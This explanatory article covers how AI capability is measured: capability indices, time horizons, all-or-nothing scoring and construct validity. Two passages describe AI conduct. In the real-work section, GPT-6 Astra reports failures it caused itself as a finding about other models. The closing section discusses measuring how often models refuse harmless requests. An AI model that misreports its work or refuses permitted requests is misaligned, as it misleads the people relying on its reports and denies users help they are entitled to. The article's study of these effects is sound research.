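METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024.

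But the two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that time horizon is approximately e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. This formula explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizons. Time horizon therefore grows roughly exponentially with capability, as in the first table of this section. The next table applies the formula, assuming the result is in minutes.

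| Model | Capability | Gain | Predicted time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 0.68 | 46 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The step from GPT-4 to o1 was almost twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 when measured in units of capability, but less than a third as large when measured in minutes.

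Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this is true only because the index is defined that way. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the earlier advance more impressive. They suggest that sparse data on the early models may explain the discrepancy.

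Time horizons give even stranger results when read as a linear scale. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, so this one update would count as more progress than everything before it. Lewis therefore argues that neither scale is linear in what people mean by capability, and doesn't recommend replacing one with the other.

Lewis also suggests that changes in the benchmarks could have produced the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The formula allows for steeper slopes, but there is a problem if the newer benchmarks measure a slightly different trait, one on which the newer models are especially strong. Lewis calls this explanation far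 from conclusive and did not refit the index on older or newer benchmarks separately.

A trend through the best models can also change because a different company takes the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025.

The shape of a recent trend can be just as uncertain. METR plotted Anthropic's internal version of the index, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the plot with other trend lines. A one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit the points quite well.

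### When two measures disagree about order

Models can change order when a different quantity is measured, though not when only the scale changes. OpenAI recently proposed that companies use pretraining loss, where lower is better, to pace AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

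Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss are up to 22 points apart on the index, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third on the index. Stretching the loss scale could not reproduce the index's ranking, so loss and the index must measure partly different things.

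For the same reason, an acceleration in loss doesn't translate into an acceleration in ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. That is strong evidence that pretraining changed, but it doesn't mean that the models' ability to carry out tasks is growing seven times faster.

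### Jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring

A sudden jump in scores can also come from steady improvement. Suppose a model passes a task only if it gets all 20 independent steps right. If its chance of success on each step is p, its chance of passing is p²⁰. In the table, ability rises one unit at a time, and p comes from the Rasch formula with a difficulty of 0.

| Ability | One step | All 20 steps |
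|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

Someone who looked only at single steps would think that progress was slowing. On the full task, models seem to go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within three units of ability. If no company had released the models with abilities of 2 and 3, the score would appear to jump from zero to 70%.

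In 2023, researchers were debating why larger models seemed to acquire skills such as arithmetic suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, found that these apparent jumps could become gradual under measures that give partial credit.

Fitting an item response model to the all-or-nothing results doesn't fully solve the problem. The log-odds of passing the full task rise by 3.8 between the first two rows but by 1.0 between the last two. An analyst who assumed a logistic curve would therefore mistakenly conclude that progress was slowing, when it was steady.

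Lewis thinks a related effect may explain part of the acceleration in time horizons. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the rest need a series of actions. If a model must get every action right to complete a long task, a small improvement in its reliability on single actions produces a large improvement in its success rate on long tasks. Progress would then seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and the scores bend upward at roughly that point.

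To check whether all-or-nothing scoring explains a jump in scores, an evaluator can score the steps separately or give partial credit. If the step scores jump too, all-or-nothing scoring isn't the whole explanation. More tries also help measure the weakest models, since a model with a 0.2% chance of passing each task would score zero on 100 tasks about 82% of the time.

The jump on the full task still matters to anyone who needs all of it done. If the task were a cyberattack with 20 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 88% to 98% would turn an occasional success into a likely one. An evaluator who tracked only the step scores could easily miss the jump.

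### Claims that hold on any scale

Some claims about ability depend only on the order of the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Stretching the scale would not change either figure, though using a different set of benchmarks might. Some comparisons of distance also hold however the scale is stretched. If A is below B and B is below C, the gap from A to C is always larger than the gap from A to B.

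Rescaling ability also leaves predicted scores on specific benchmarks unchanged, because the curves that relate ability to score change with the scale. Epoch AI gives such predictions for two benchmarks of equal difficulty.

| Index | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain corresponds to 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other, and these figures are more informative than calling the gain large or small. Actual scores are a useful check on such predictions. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort with an index of 142 and scores of 78% on a set of mock AIME problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

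The scale used for ability doesn't affect whether a model has already passed a threshold, but it does affect the forecast of when a future model will. If the three models in the first table continue in a straight line, the next one reaches an ability of 4 after one more year. On the exponential scale, the same level is 54.6, and a straight line at the latest pace takes 2.7 years to reach it.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) finds that models have already passed every human group in its comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence, it projects that they will pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028 if the trend stays linear. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifts its estimates of when models pass human groups by a few months to years.

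The distinction also matters for limits on AI development. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes using a capability measure such as the ECI as one part of a system for pacing frontier models. If a limit were written only as an index value, its meaning could shift. Epoch AI says new data can change existing scores and it may revisit the two models that fix the scale. Naming the tasks and pass rates as well would keep the limit's meaning the same.

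## Test the estimated trait against evidence outside the benchmark

A good fit shows only that one trait summarises these responses. In a test of medical reasoning, that trait could be medical reasoning or skill at getting through long case notes. Relabelling the benchmark as a reading test would leave every ability, difficulty and fit statistic the same.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measurement captures what it claims to measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 AI benchmarks, only 53% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

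### Accuracy and ability are different definitions of capability

Before looking for outside evidence, an evaluator has to decide what "capability" means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that most evaluations skip this step. By reporting average accuracy, they implicitly adopt classical test theory, an early twentieth-century approach with a simple formula:

observed score = true score + error

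Classical test theory assumes that measurement errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true score. Capability is then average performance on this kind of question, and every question counts equally. Item response theory instead treats capability as a latent trait, and some questions can count for more than others.

The two definitions can therefore rank the same models differently, as with C and D in the five-model example at the start. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two measures suit different purposes. Someone who needs answers to a fixed list of routine questions should care about the average, but ability may better predict results on other questions.

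A third definition treats capability as a list of skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the analyst specifies which skills each item requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, and in one common version of the model, only a test-taker with both skills is likely to pass. Suppose a test has four addition items and four subtraction items. One AI model passes all the addition items and no others, while another passes two of each kind. Both score 50% and have the same Rasch ability, but only the first looks as if it has mastered a skill.

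Jo and Wilson applied four definitions to the responses of seven small open models on eight language tasks. Accuracy and ability mostly ranked the models the same way, although ability separated some models with similar accuracy. The skill estimates depended more on the definition. In a simple skill model, only a lack of social reasoning could explain poor movie recommendations. A skill model that also included world knowledge produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same responses. A finding that these language models were weak at social reasoning would therefore partly reflect which skills the researchers chose to include.

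### Unseen items and reworded items

There are four main kinds of outside evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are usually unseen items, reworded items, new benchmarks and real work.

The easiest test is to predict held-out responses, as several of the studies above did. But the held-out items have the same authors, format and grader as the rest, so any quirk the two sets share makes the prediction look better. Predicting responses to newly written items is a stricter test because no model can have memorised them.

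Rewording an item changes something that held-out items usually leave alone. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark normally asks each question in only one way, and that the same people or software write all the questions. They add a term to the classical formula:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + error

If the benchmark's style lowers a model's score by five points, another 10,000 questions in the same style won't correct the score. The drop looks like a lack of capability under both classical test theory and item response theory.

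To measure the effect, the researchers had each model answer every question 20 times in the task's original wording and 20 times across 20 alternative wordings, drawn at random for each question from a set of about 150. They also changed the order of any answer options. Accuracy on the original wording differed from accuracy on the alternatives by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered the score of one Llama model but raised the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model, so no single correction would work for all three.

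Some rankings changed too. On questions about causation with the original wording, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each scored higher than a larger model from the same family. Averaging over the alternative wordings reversed both rankings.

These shifts are too large to be prediction noise, which would typically move the difference by no more than about one point with 250 questions and 20 tries at each. But some of the change may come from the order of the options rather than the wording.

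The paper's other measure is less convincing. The paper reports that a model's result on a single question typically varied by 10 to 50 points from one wording to another. But the model seems to have answered each wording only once, so every result was either 0 or 100%. A model with a 50% chance of passing, whatever the wording, would vary by 50 points on this measure, and one with a 95% chance would vary by about 10. Chance alone could therefore produce the whole range. Collecting several responses to each wording would separate the effect of wording from chance.

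The seven models had at most seven billion parameters. In a smaller test, scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shifted by up to about 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA. Those models are also old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. An analyst can check by re-estimating ability from reworded items and seeing whether the models still rank in the same order.

Rewording isn't always the stricter test. Xiao and Cheng's contaminated models had memorised paraphrases, and only newly written items exposed them.

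### New benchmarks: when two tests of validity disagree

A new benchmark can change the questions, format and grader at once. Zhu used scores from different benchmarks to test whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or the multi-step use of tools, measure anything beyond general test-taking. Zhu took the scores from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The main sample was 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and two tests of agents that talk to users while operating tools.

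In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so Zhu first removed the part of each score that release date could predict. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed the test. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. But no criterion supported extracting three, and that factor was closely related to the other two.

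For the predictive test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. He repeatedly fitted the prediction to four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average share of the variance in the economic scores that each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
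| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| All three factors | 81% |

The three factors had a lower mean squared error than the plain average, by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench, one of the agent tests. The 11% seems surprising given the strong general factor in these scores. One possible explanation is that the analysis spread the general trait over three related factors, so no single factor captures all of it.

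Zhu argues that the two tests disagree because they apply different standards. In the original scores, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, and it would have needed to exceed 1.57 to count as a factor. A second dimension can be too weak to pass that threshold and still improve a prediction slightly.

Better weighting could also explain part of the improvement without any second trait. The plain average counts every benchmark equally, while a prediction from three factors can give more weight to the benchmarks that best measure the general trait. The benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average, so if there were only one trait, the average of 11 of them would capture about 98% of its variance. A perfect measure of that trait would then raise the 77% to about 79%, so weighting could account for roughly half of the gain at most.

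The result also depends on the prediction method. The three factors predicted better than the average with both linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the information the average leaves out isn't specific to economic work.

Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark partly from scores on the other three, and did not run the stricter test of withholding all four together. The results support publishing the separate scores alongside an overall index, but they do not support calling what the economic benchmarks have in common a separate economic capability.

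### Rating what each item demands

Zhu's method needs results from dozens of models on the new benchmark. Similarly, an ordinary item response fit can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has been tested on. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid both limits by rating what an item demands instead of inferring its difficulty from which models fail it.

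The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. One well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

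GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with a consensus of five people.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They fit a curve to the model's pass rate at each level of demand and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. For knowledge of natural science, this gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct an ability of 4.3. Unlike an item response estimate, this estimate doesn't change when other models join or leave the study, because it uses only that model's responses.

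Zhou and colleagues also argue that the ability doesn't depend on the mix of items. The Llama model passed 62% of the roughly 3,800 items used for that estimate. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its pass rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. This example favours the method because the copies are exactly as hard as the originals. New items correctly rated 5 might be harder in ways the rubric doesn't measure. All items above level 5 also share the top category, so adding much harder ones could lower the pass rate there and change the estimate.

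The ratings can explain a failure as well as predict one. If an item demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, and that gap is a possible reason. For more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the ratings as input. On familiar kinds of tasks, these predictors told passes from failures about as well as predictors that used the items' text, and their probabilities were more accurate. On new tasks and benchmarks, they did substantially better than the text-based predictors.

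That is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that each scale measures the demand it is named for, because items rated high on one scale tend to be rated high on others, and a few pairs of scales correlate above 0.8. The rubrics also describe demands in terms people understand, and an item may be hard for a model for reasons those terms don't cover.

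### Real work

Real work is the strongest of the four tests because the result has to be good enough for someone to use. It also includes difficulties that benchmarks often leave out, such as finding the relevant context and deciding what matters.

In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level on the data centre analysis.

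Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each score is the share of a task's rubric requirements that the output meets, and that an employee's work would have to meet all of them. In that earlier round, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the work, because it may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who missed this error could have drawn the wrong conclusion from an otherwise competent report.

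The 17-point gap is uncertain if the November round had few tasks. The October round had 11, according to Epoch AI. If the November round had a similar number, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, an average gap of 17 points would be only just significant at the 5% level.

Even if the gap is real, the index may still predict work performance well across a wide range of models, but an employer couldn't use it to choose between these two for Epoch's tasks. One reason could be that an overall index hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous generation, in which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Those two models scored the same on Epoch's tasks in October, though, so a model that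 leads in software engineering won't necessarily do better at work.

Epoch's tasks aren't a random sample of its work either. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This keeps the test from saturating, but the average then leaves out some work that models can already do. Other workplaces will also have different tasks and standards.

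### What would connect a refusal trait to deployment

For safety traits, the relevant evidence outside the benchmark is how models behave with real users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues derived refusal strictness from responses to benchmark prompts, so connecting it to deployment requires data from deployment. Jo and Wilson mention deployment failures and safety incidents as outcomes that evaluators may want a benchmark to predict.

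An evaluator could estimate the strictness of several models before release and write down predictions based on those estimates. After release, reviewers would measure the share of harmful requests each model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Stricter models should answer fewer of the harmful requests and refuse more of the harmless ones, while models that are better at telling the two apart could make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

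Harmful requests may be rare, so measuring the first rate could require reviewing a very large number of requests. Suppose one in 10,000 requests is harmful, and one model answers 1% of the harmful ones while another answers 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, reviewers would need about 2,300 harmful requests per model, which would mean starting with about 23 million requests for each. An automatic filter could pick out likely cases for review, but it would tend to miss requests that users had disguised, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the requests it didn't flag.

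Counts of reported incidents are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A popular model will have more incidents than an equally strict but obscure one. The counts also depend on who uses the model, whether separate software blocks some of its answers, and how hard people look for problems.

Randomly assigning similar users to a stricter or a more lenient version of the same model would remove most of these differences. But a company might reasonably refuse to release the more lenient version. It could instead send real user requests, with personal details removed, to several models in a closed test. That would show how each model responds to realistic wording, but not what users would try after a refusal. Testers given a fixed amount of time with each model could make those further attempts.

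The evaluator would then check whether strictness predicts the two rates better than simpler information, such as a model's developer, release date and general capability. This check needs results from many models. With only ten, a correlation of 0.6 between strictness and the rate of harmful answers would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so even a fairly strong relationship could be due to chance.
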